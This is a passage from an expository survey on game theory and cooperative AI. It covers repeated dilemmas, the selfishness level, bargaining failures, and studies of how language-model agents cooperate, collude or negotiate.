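Very patient agents could therefore get arbitrarily close to 12, but they would have no reason to, because each additional round of modesty lowers the pair's combined payoff by 3. Of these patterns, they prefer turn-taking, which is the worst for the outsiders. Threats that sustain cooperation between two agents can also sustain collusion against everyone else, so if the agents can talk and choose an equilibrium together, repetition gets them to the players' optimum and leaves an all-parties shortfall of 1.

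Repetition can also lower all-parties welfare. The folk theorem implies that the repeated game can have equilibria that are only slightly better for the agents than the previous section's rotation, in which both are greedy in every third round. All-parties welfare in these equilibria is barely above 6⅔, compared with 8 at the worst equilibrium of the single game.

### How far incentives lie from the optimum

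Repetition does not change the payoffs of each round. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) instead measures how much the payoffs would have to change before agents would choose the social optimum in a single round. It adds a multiple α of social welfare to every player's payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. It is zero if an optimum is already such an equilibrium.

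With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when α ≥ 2, so the selfishness level is 2. This equals the defector's gain of 2 divided by the resulting loss of 1 in social welfare, a ratio that Apt and Schäfer call the *appeal factor*. When a game has only one social optimum, its selfishness level is the largest appeal factor among the profitable departures from that optimum.

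In the running example, the selfishness level is zero if only the players count, because the optimum, with one greedy agent, is already an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer add up only the players' payoffs, but the calculation extends naturally to outsiders. If outsiders count, an agent that turns greedy while its partner is modest gains 3 and lowers the total payoff by 1, so the level is 3. Each agent would stay modest only if, in addition to valuing its own payoff, it gave the total three times as much weight.

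Adding the same constant to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not the selfishness level, which also stays the same if every payoff doubles. However, the selfishness level doesn't measure the size of the loss. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, the shortfall would fall from 4 to 2, but the selfishness level would still be 2. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, there is a game that has both.

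One example is the *public goods game*, in which n players contribute to a fund that is multiplied by c and then divided equally. The price of stability is c for any group size. The selfishness level is (1 − c/n) / (c − 1). For c = 1.5, it is 1 in a group of three and approaches 2 as the group grows, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what they put in. This fits experiments with people, who tend to contribute less as the share they get back shrinks.

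Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. The reason is that a firm can depart from the optimum by a tiny amount. Near the optimum, a small increase in output brings the firm a small gain but an even smaller loss in total profit, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase shrinks. The shortfall can still be small. With two firms, no costs and a price of 1 minus total output, the maximum total profit is 0.25. Adding a weight of just α = 1 brings the equilibrium to about 0.245, which is 98% of the maximum. An infinite level therefore means that no finite weight reaches the optimum exactly, and it is compatible with getting very close. (The "optimum" here also leaves out the customers, who pay a higher price than they would in the ordinary equilibrium.)

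The selfishness level requires a table or formula for the payoffs. Willis and colleagues extend the idea to *Markov games*, in which agents act over many steps in a changing world, such as their apple-picking simulation. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. A higher level means that less sharing is needed, so the scale runs opposite to the selfishness level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the self-interest level is 0.6, because a lone defector who keeps 60% of its reward of 5 gets 3, the same as under mutual cooperation.

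Nobody can list every strategy in such a simulation, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They first train them on their own rewards, which tends to produce selfish behaviour, and then increase the shared portion step by step. If agents that start out selfish learn to cooperate, the incentives are probably strong enough. In one seven-agent environment, the total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. More sharing brought no further improvement, which puts the self-interest level at about 0.29.

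The estimate depends on how well the agents learn. Willis and colleagues compare each total with the best total any of their trained groups achieved, since they don't know the true optimum. If every group misses the same better way of playing, the method will not detect the loss.

### Language models in games played once

The benchmark of Cobben and colleagues shows how often language models miss the optimum in games played only once. They had a language model turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into stories, each with the payoff structure of one of six games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast advised accelerating, and Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits.

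The benchmark gives each model both sides of a scenario separately and checks whether the two answers together produce the highest total payoff. The table gives the 15 models' average success rate and the range from worst to best.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36–92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20–85% |
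| Coordination (the sides must match) | 180 | 80% | 50–92% |
| Battle of the Sexes (they must match but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% | 23–68% |
| No Conflict (one option is best for both) | 28 | 100% | 96–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall success rate, at 87%, and Qwen3 30B the lowest, at 33%. The models missed the optimum in 39% of cases, for reasons that differ by game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, missing the optimum can be the rational choice for each side. In Stag Hunt, the optimum is itself an equilibrium, so a model that misses it has failed to trust or predict its counterpart, which in this test is another copy of itself. When different models played each other, success rates were 6 percentage points lower on average.

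The choice of welfare measure matters only in Chicken (see the first section), where the scores are also the most sensitive to small changes in the invented payoffs. In a third of the Chicken scenarios, mutual cooperation exactly ties with one side giving way, so such changes can alter which answer counts as right.

A bigger limitation for measuring harm is that all misses count the same. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defection lowers the players' total payoff by 1 and mutual defection lowers it by 4, so a model with fewer misses could have a larger average shortfall. Playing each game only once also rules out the threats and promises that make cooperation rational between patient agents.

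When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. The payoffs alone favour defection, so much of the cooperation in the table seems to be a response to the stories.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five changes to the rules on six of the models. Before the changes, these models chose the optimum in 62% of cases. The changes were non-binding messages, binding contracts, penalties for breaking an agreement, side payments, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. All five raised that rate on average, from 3 points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. In Chicken, however, models often drove straight on when they learned that the other side would swerve, and the rate of crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

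The mediator's success is hard to explain by incentives alone. A recommendation can help two parties choose the same option, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma defection remains more profitable. Part of the gain probably comes from models following advice, which an agent built to maximise its owner's profit might not do.

### Repetition and its alternatives in practice

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that change the incentives. Six language models played four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and each was told to maximise its own points. Without these rules, five of the six defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game.

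Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the defectors, although it had chosen the optimum in 75% of Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories. The instruction to maximise points and the lack of a story probably explain the difference. A model's rate of cooperation in one test therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

Earlier studies found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than others. But in tests by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not its reasoning was switched on, and a small model without special reasoning training defected too. Cobben and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and the welfare it achieved. Stronger reasoning may help a model find the selfish choice, but recent models find it without much reasoning.

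Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms:

- Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under *reputation*, partners change every round, but players see a record of what their new partner did before. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under *mediation*, a player can let a third party act for it. The mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise, so delegating becomes safe.
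- Under *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector who had to pay the cooperator 3 would keep only 2, less than the 3 from cooperating.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. If some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the proof also assumes that the players are likely enough to play again. It uses grim-trigger threats to return to the original equilibrium. As with the folk theorem, universal defection remains an equilibrium in the dilemmas they tested.

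The mechanisms differed widely in practice. The scores below are averages over the four games, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. They reflect how much welfare the players lose, which a count of misses does not. The last column gives the score after a simulated selection process in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
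|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition closed more than half of the gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference, as the theory predicts, because the threshold for the payoffs used is again ½ and every value tested was above it. Reputation did much worse, and extra information about past partners made it worse still. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so the records did little to reward good behaviour.

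The scores after selection are encouraging, but selection raises cooperation partly by removing the models that handle a mechanism badly, and real users may not switch models so readily. Without a mechanism, selection removes the cooperators and pushes the score towards zero.

The mechanisms also serve only the agents that take part, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms could help agents collude at others' expense. In the game with a yield of 10, a contract between the two agents can only transfer payoffs between them. They have 6 to share if both are modest and 9 if one is greedy, so they would sign a contract that lets both gain from greed.

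## Greedy demands and clashing ideas of a fair split

Bargaining usually offers many ways to cooperate, and the parties prefer different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, there is one obvious way to cooperate, and the difficulty is giving each player a reason to choose it. The simplest model of such bargaining is the *Nash demand game*, which John Nash published in 1953. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that sum. The game with a yield of 10 is a version in which the only permitted demands are 3 and 6.

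Suppose the sum is 1 and agent 1 demands 0.7. Agent 2's best reply is exactly 0.3, because asking for less gives up money and asking for more brings nothing. Agent 1's best reply to 0.3 is 0.7, so this pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. Every other pair that adds up to 1 is also an equilibrium, including 0.99 and 0.01, and all of them have a welfare shortfall of zero. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to demand everything and get nothing, since neither gains by asking for less while the other demands it all. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is infinite.

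With so many equilibria, an agent's share depends on what its opponent expects it to demand. If agent 1 can convince agent 2 that it will demand 0.9, agent 2 can do no better than ask for the remaining 0.1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede, for example by making a public promise that would be hard to break. If both agents commit to demanding 0.9, they get nothing.

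Nash proposed a way to choose among the equilibria. Suppose the agents are slightly unsure how large the sum is, so that demands of x and y succeed with a probability P that falls smoothly as x + y rises. Agent 1 maximises xP, which requires P + xP′ = 0, where P′ is the derivative of P with respect to x + y. Agent 2's condition is P + yP′ = 0. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so the equal split is the only equilibrium with any chance of agreement. When the agents value money differently, the same method selects the split with the highest Nash product. The argument assumes that both agents estimate P in the same way, which is doubtful if they were trained separately by different companies.

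### When a greedy demand pays

Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 is equally likely to demand any amount between 0 and 0.6. A demand of 0.4 is then sure to succeed. A higher demand x succeeds only if agent 2 asks for no more than 1 − x, which has probability (1 − x) / 0.6. Agent 1's expected payoff is therefore x(1 − x) / 0.6, which is highest at x = 0.5.

| Agent 1's demand | Chance of breakdown | Agent 1's expected payoff | Agent 2's expected payoff | Total welfare |
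|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

If agent 1 raises its demand from 0.4 to 0.5, it gets an extra 0.1 five times out of six and loses 0.4 the sixth time, for an average gain of 0.017. Agent 2 now gets nothing when it asks for between 0.5 and 0.6, so it loses 0.092 on average, five and a half times what agent 1 gains. This is a *greedy demand*, one that raises the demander's expected payoff but lowers others' expected payoffs by more.

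The safe demand leaves a shortfall of 0.3, because agent 2 asks for only 0.3 on average and the rest goes unclaimed. The greedy demand reduces the unclaimed part to 0.208 but adds 0.167 from breakdowns, so the shortfall rises to 0.375. An agent that cared even slightly about the shortfall would not make the greedy demand. If agent 1 added half of total welfare to its own payoff, as in Apt and Schäfer's method, its best demand would be exactly 0.4, the safe demand.

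Agent 1's temptation to be greedy also depends on what it expects agent 2 to demand. If agent 2 never asked for more than half, agent 1 could safely demand 0.5 and would not do better by demanding more. Greed benefits agent 1 here because agent 2 might also be greedy, and a safe demand would have to be low enough to be compatible with a greedy one.

Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, designed learning agents that play the game repeatedly. Each agent's reward combines its own profit with a measure of how fully the pair uses the available money, and each agent learns to predict the other's behavior from its past demands. In simulations, this design coordinated the agents' demands and raised both the rate of agreement and the individual profits.

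Asking for more can also be a mistake. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players see discs on a board and simultaneously choose which of them should get each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The paper pairs two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with choices that people had made in an earlier study. When the models' prompt was greedy instead of cooperative, the larger model's average payoff fell from 29.1 to 27.3, and that of the people paired with it fell from 32.9 to 31.5. The smaller model's average fell from 29.9 to 25.3, and that of its human counterparts from 18.1 to 15.0. Because the models' own payoffs fell too, these were not greedy demands in the sense above.

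An early test of greed among language models had more parties and real conversation. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six copies of GPT-4 negotiate five issues in a project such as an airport. Each party had a secret score for every option and a minimum score it would accept. A deal needed the support of at least five parties, including the project's leader and a funder with a veto, and about 55 of the 720 possible deals met this condition. In the standard version, every party had instructions to prefer any acceptable deal to none. In the greedy version, one or two parties had instructions to maximise their own scores while still aiming for an agreement.

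The parties reached agreement in 81% of games when all of them were willing to compromise, 57% when one party with reservations about the project was greedy, 65% when two parties that stood to benefit from it were greedy, and 27% when the leader was greedy. With only 20 runs of each version, the differences among the first three rates could partly be chance, but the drop to 27% is too large for chance to explain.

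If the parties failed to agree, each got its minimum score. A leader whose chance of agreement falls from 81% to 27% therefore needs three times as much above its minimum in successful deals to break even. The single greedy party with reservations would need about 1.4 times as much. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the final deal could over-reward a greedy party at the expense of the others or the leader.

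### When both sides are trying to be fair

Bargaining can also break down without greed. In the game with a yield of 10, suppose one fishing fleet thinks the larger share should go to whoever fished the lake first. The other thinks it should go to whoever has more families to feed. If each principle favours the fleet that holds it, each fleet demands 6 and neither receives anything. Each would have accepted 3 if a principle it recognised had assigned it that share.

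Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the term *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* for cases where players disagree about which principle should decide among outcomes that benefit everyone. They represent each principle by a welfare function, such as the sum of the players' payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off player. Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing.

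The sum of the players' payoffs is higher if both choose Bach (5, against 4 for Stravinsky), but the worst-off player gets more if both choose Stravinsky (2, against 1). The Nash product of expected payoffs is highest if they toss a coin between the two, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Each option is therefore best by some reasonable principle. But if one player follows the sum and the other follows the worst-off player's payoff, they go to different concerts and get nothing. This outcome falls short by both measures, by 5 on the first player's and by 2 on the second's.

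The problem depends on the game being asymmetric. A welfare function is *impartial* if it ignores which player is which. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, every impartial welfare function would support a fair coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some unreasonable demands. In a choice between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial principle supports the second pair, because swapping the players' payoffs in the first pair gives 10 and 15, which is better for both players than 1 and 11.

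#### Training agents separately

Stastny and colleagues tested small learning agents in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the *Coin Game* each had a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. The other two games, the repeated concert game and a modified Coin Game, were asymmetric bargaining problems. In the modified Coin Game, both players must step on the most valuable coins together, and these coins benefit one player more. Always taking them gives the highest total payoff, while a more equal outcome requires sometimes letting the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own.

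Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned to cooperate in a way that maximised a given welfare function, and switched to punishment when their opponent defected. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the sum of the players' rewards and an *inequity-averse* version that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards. Other agents used LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how each player's learning affects the other's and has no explicit welfare function.

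Agents trained together did well in all four games. Agents trained separately usually still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same welfare function and much worse if they followed different ones. Even LOLA agents, with no built-in principle, settled on different concerts in different training runs and then failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents also mistook some of their opponents' attempts at fairness for defection and punished them.

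One remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow more than one principle. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the opponent seems to be following a different function from the list, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed functions. The table gives scores for separately trained agents in the modified Coin Game. Each outcome is scored by whichever of the two welfare functions rates it more highly, from 0 for a complete failure to cooperate to 1 for the best result.

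| One player accepts | Other accepts sum only | Other accepts inequity-averse only | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If one player is flexible, the worst score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it is. The score of 0.92 also comes from two players with different principles, but with the principles swapped. This is probably because each player then held the principle that favoured its opponent, so neither demanded more than the other was willing to give. Disagreement about fairness seems to do the most damage when each player holds the principle that favours itself.

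#### The cost of being flexible

An agent that accepts either principle will follow its opponent's if the opponent accepts only one. In the concert game, two flexible players average 3 and 1.5 if they are equally likely to settle on either concert, not counting the rounds they lose before settling. If only the first player is flexible, both get 2, and if only the second is, they get 4 and 1. If neither is flexible, they get nothing. Choosing between a flexible and a rigid agent is therefore a game of Chicken, like the one over shares, because each owner does best with a rigid agent against a flexible opponent and worst when both agents are rigid.

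Stastny and colleagues argue that no better design can remove this trade-off. Suppose the first player's strategy belongs to the equilibrium that pays 4 and 1, so the second player cannot gain by departing from it. If the second player insists on Stravinsky anyway, it can get no more than 1, since otherwise departing would be profitable. By the same reasoning, the first player gets no more than 2. Two agents that cannot be exploited in this sense and hold opposing principles can therefore achieve a total of at most 3 out of a possible 5.

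These experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the lists of principles were short and fixed in advance. Language models can at least discuss which principle to use, and in some settings they seldom fail to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), they reached a deal in 98.9% of simulated supply-chain negotiations, though often after costly delay when one side lacked information about the other. When breakdown is this rare, how the agents divide the gains matters more than whether they reach a deal.

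### Equal totals from different conduct

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents trade. Each game had three players and chips in two, three or four colours. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of each other colour varied between players, from $0.10 to $1.00 per chip, and players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals per game. If both other players accepted a proposal, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade.

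The total gain from trade is highest when chips go to the players who value them most, with the limit that nobody may end up worse off than at the start. Qian and colleagues calculated this maximum for each game and measured the share of it that the players achieved. They recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three, and repeated the games with groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible set of values that the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain to itself and updates these probabilities after every acceptance or refusal.

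The table covers the three-colour games. The middle columns give the proposer's average gain from proposals that led to a trade and from those that did not, and the last column gives the number of chips offered per chip requested in completed trades.

| Players | Share of maximum gain | Proposer's gain, accepted | Proposer's gain, rejected | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
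| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved almost the same total, and the difference was well within chance. People mostly proposed one-for-one chip swaps, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o offered far more chips than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and then could not make better trades later, while people more often missed good trades that were still open to them.

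The Bayesian agents made the most aggressive proposals, and the others often refused them, yet these groups had the smallest shortfall. In the demand game, aggression lowers the total because a refusal destroys the whole sum. Here a refusal uses up only one of nine turns, and the Bayesian agents learn something from it about the others' values. They also accepted every trade that benefited them at all, so even a lopsided offer to them went through if it left them some gain. Qian and colleagues caution that their game suits these agents unusually well, since the values never change and no player has a reputation to protect.

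Each group contained only one kind of player, so the totals don't show what would happen in a mixed group. An agent that routinely gives away 1.77 chips for each one it receives doesn't harm its owner's group when everybody else does the same. Against a Bayesian agent, it would probably hand over most of the gains, but the total might not fall. Qian and colleagues warn that other negotiators could exploit such generosity, and that people might become more aggressive once they learned to expect it.

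GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer models may not share their particular habits, but *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a related weakness. Language-model negotiators could usually state what their counterparts wanted but made poor use of it. They didn't reliably require concessions in return for their own, and opening offers strongly influenced the result. A good final total is therefore weak evidence that an agent can protect its owner against a tougher opponent.

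### Abler agents and larger shares

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, tested whether more capable agents make deals that benefit both sides. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models, which divided items, bargained over treaties and decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and varied the number of agents and how far their interests conflicted.

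As agents became more able, they captured more of the available value together, and the stronger agents took more from the weaker ones. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater general ability stopped bringing steady improvement when competition was intense.

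Measuring exploitation requires a standard for a fair share. A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution, the split with the highest Nash product, for items and treaties. For shared projects it uses *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each party pays in proportion to how much it values the project. By these standards, exploitation was strongest in the item and treaty games. But Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable under gaps in ability than the other two games, so the ranking of the games may depend on the measure or the range of models.

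Together, the two effects can reduce the shortfall while leaving the weaker party worse off. Suppose two equally able agents could share 10 units but reach a total of only 8, taking 4 each. One owner then switches to an abler agent, and the total rises to 9, split 6 to 3. The shortfall halves, but the weaker side loses a unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement.

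Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a better predictor of which side got the larger share than the model's capability rank was. The owner's instructions mattered even more. The level of patience that the prompt specified for an agent accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains.

Training can have a similar effect. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that learned to negotiate by maximising its own gain. This kind of reward doesn't distinguish between creating value and taking it from the other side. The model extracted more than twice as much as far larger models did, including a version of GPT-5.4 set to reason at length.

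A shortfall based on the sum doesn't distinguish greedy demands from clashing ideas of a fair split either, since it ignores how value is divided. If one agent demands 0.9 and the other settles for 0.1, the shares still add up to 1, so there is no shortfall.

In the earlier example with an uncertain opponent, a successful greedy demand even reduces the shortfall. When a demand of 0.5 succeeds, agent 1 gets 0.1 more than it would from the safe demand and agent 2 gets the same, so total welfare is 0.1 higher. All of the harm comes from the one case in six that ends in breakdown. Greed lowers welfare once the failed negotiations are counted, but someone who examined only the completed deals would conclude that it raised welfare.

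## Private information and delay

Two reasonable parties can miss a deal that would benefit them both because neither knows what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a seller has a boat that is worth nothing to her. A buyer values it at between 0 and 1, and the seller considers every amount equally likely. If she sets a price of p, the boat sells with probability 1 − p, so she expects to earn p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Half the time the buyer's value is below ½ and the boat goes unsold, although a sale would have created value. The expected gain from trade is 3/8, instead of the ½ it would be if the boat always sold.

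The buyer could tell the seller that the boat is worth only 0.3 to him. But he would have the same incentive to say this if it were worth 0.9, so she has no reason to believe him. Unlike a dispute over fairness, this failure can occur even when the parties agree on every principle.

### Why no rules can secure every worthwhile deal

In the boat example, a fixed price of 0 would remove the loss, because the boat would always go to the buyer and both sides know that the seller has no use for it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no rule can remove the loss when both sides have private information and either might value the object more.

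Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. The seller's cost of giving it up, s, and the buyer's value, b, are independent random amounts. Each party knows its own amount but only the probabilities of the other's. The two ranges overlap, and every amount within them is possible. Both parties are risk-neutral, and each one's payoff is simply the value of the object plus or minus money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of the following requirements:

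- The object changes hands whenever b is above s, and never when b is below s.
- Each party, knowing its own amount, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

The theorem covers every procedure, including open-ended conversation, because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their true amounts and then carry out their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, since a profitable lie would correspond to a profitable change of strategy in the original procedure. So it is enough to show that no mediator who gets honest answers can meet all the requirements.

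In the standard case, the buyer's value b and the seller's cost s are both uniform between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value b trades with probability b, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, b + ε, could claim to have value b and would gain ε more than a buyer with value b whenever trade occurred. To keep that buyer honest, the mediator must let the buyer's expected payoff rise with b at rate b. A buyer with value b must therefore expect at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

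For both to report their values honestly, the buyer and seller must therefore expect to gain a total of 1/3. But the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s only half the time, and by 1/3 on average when it does, so efficient trade creates an expected gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

The impossibility result doesn't hold under all conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others. But full efficiency is impossible again if every cost from 1 to 4 and every value from 0 to 3 has even a small chance of occurring. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assume instead that people want the object more as they get richer, and show that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't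 depend too strongly on private information. They also cite a series of results in which the inefficiency fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### The second-best optimum

The payments needed to induce honest reports exceed the gains from efficient trade, so some worthwhile trades have to be given up. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best mechanism drops the least valuable ones, allowing trade only if b exceeds s by at least ¼. The difference d = b − s has density 1 − d for positive d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from ¼ to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 that full efficiency would bring.

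A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches this figure. Buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with cost s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. But a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only 0.42, so they don't trade and forgo a joint gain of 0.2.

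| Procedure | Chance of a deal | Expected gain | Share of full efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever b is above s (needs a subsidy) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Seller names a price, buyer accepts or refuses | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of ½ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

Splitting the difference loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because the deals that fail are worth the least.

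Economists call the social optimum the *first-best*, which is 1/6 here. The *second-best*, the optimum given what the parties can know and enforce, is 9/64. If the seller names the price, welfare is 1/8, about 0.042 below the first-best. Private information makes 0.026 of this shortfall unavoidable, and better rules could recover the remaining 0.016.

The first-best is the appropriate benchmark for measuring what the parties lose, including unavoidable losses, but an agent's conduct should be compared with the second-best. Against the first-best, two agents playing the best possible equilibrium would appear to fall 16% short of what they should have achieved.

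The difference between the first-best and the second-best can be much larger than 16%. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second-best is always at least half of the first-best when value and cost are independent, and that no higher fraction holds in general. Previous results had placed the worst-case fraction between 0.317 and 0.736. So two agents who achieve half of the first-best may be doing as well as possible, though in the uniform case they would be achieving only 59% of what is attainable.

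Studies of language models usually measure shortfall against the first-best. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. The theorem makes such a gap unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the agents came close to the second-best. Qian and colleagues note that traders are unlikely to reach the full-information optimum in their chip game. The 41% of possible gains that people missed in the three-colour version therefore probably includes some that no group could have captured.

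The second-best is harder to use as a standard because it depends on the probabilities of different values and costs, which an observer may not know. It also assumes that agents misrepresent their values whenever doing so benefits them. Two agents who always named their true values in the split-the-difference game would reach the first-best.

One-sided honesty also raises the total gain, but it leaves the honest party worse off. If the buyer always offers his true value and the seller knows he does this, her best asking price is (1 + 2s)/3. The expected gain is then 4/27, or 0.148, which is above the second-best of 0.141. The seller gets three quarters of this gain, while the buyer averages 0.037, about half of the 0.070 he would get in equilibrium.

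Language models may differ in how well they fit the assumption. In an auction test in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one, though its other bids were close to its value. Honesty was the best strategy under the auction's rules, so the test doesn't show what either model would do when lying would benefit it.

### Delay as partial breakdown

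A buyer who can't prove a low value with words can sometimes show it by waiting. A buyer who values a boat at 0.9 loses more from each round without it than one who values it at 0.3, so refusing an early offer is evidence of a low value. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which sellers' offers fell over time, buyers' offers rose, and more patient buyers paid less.

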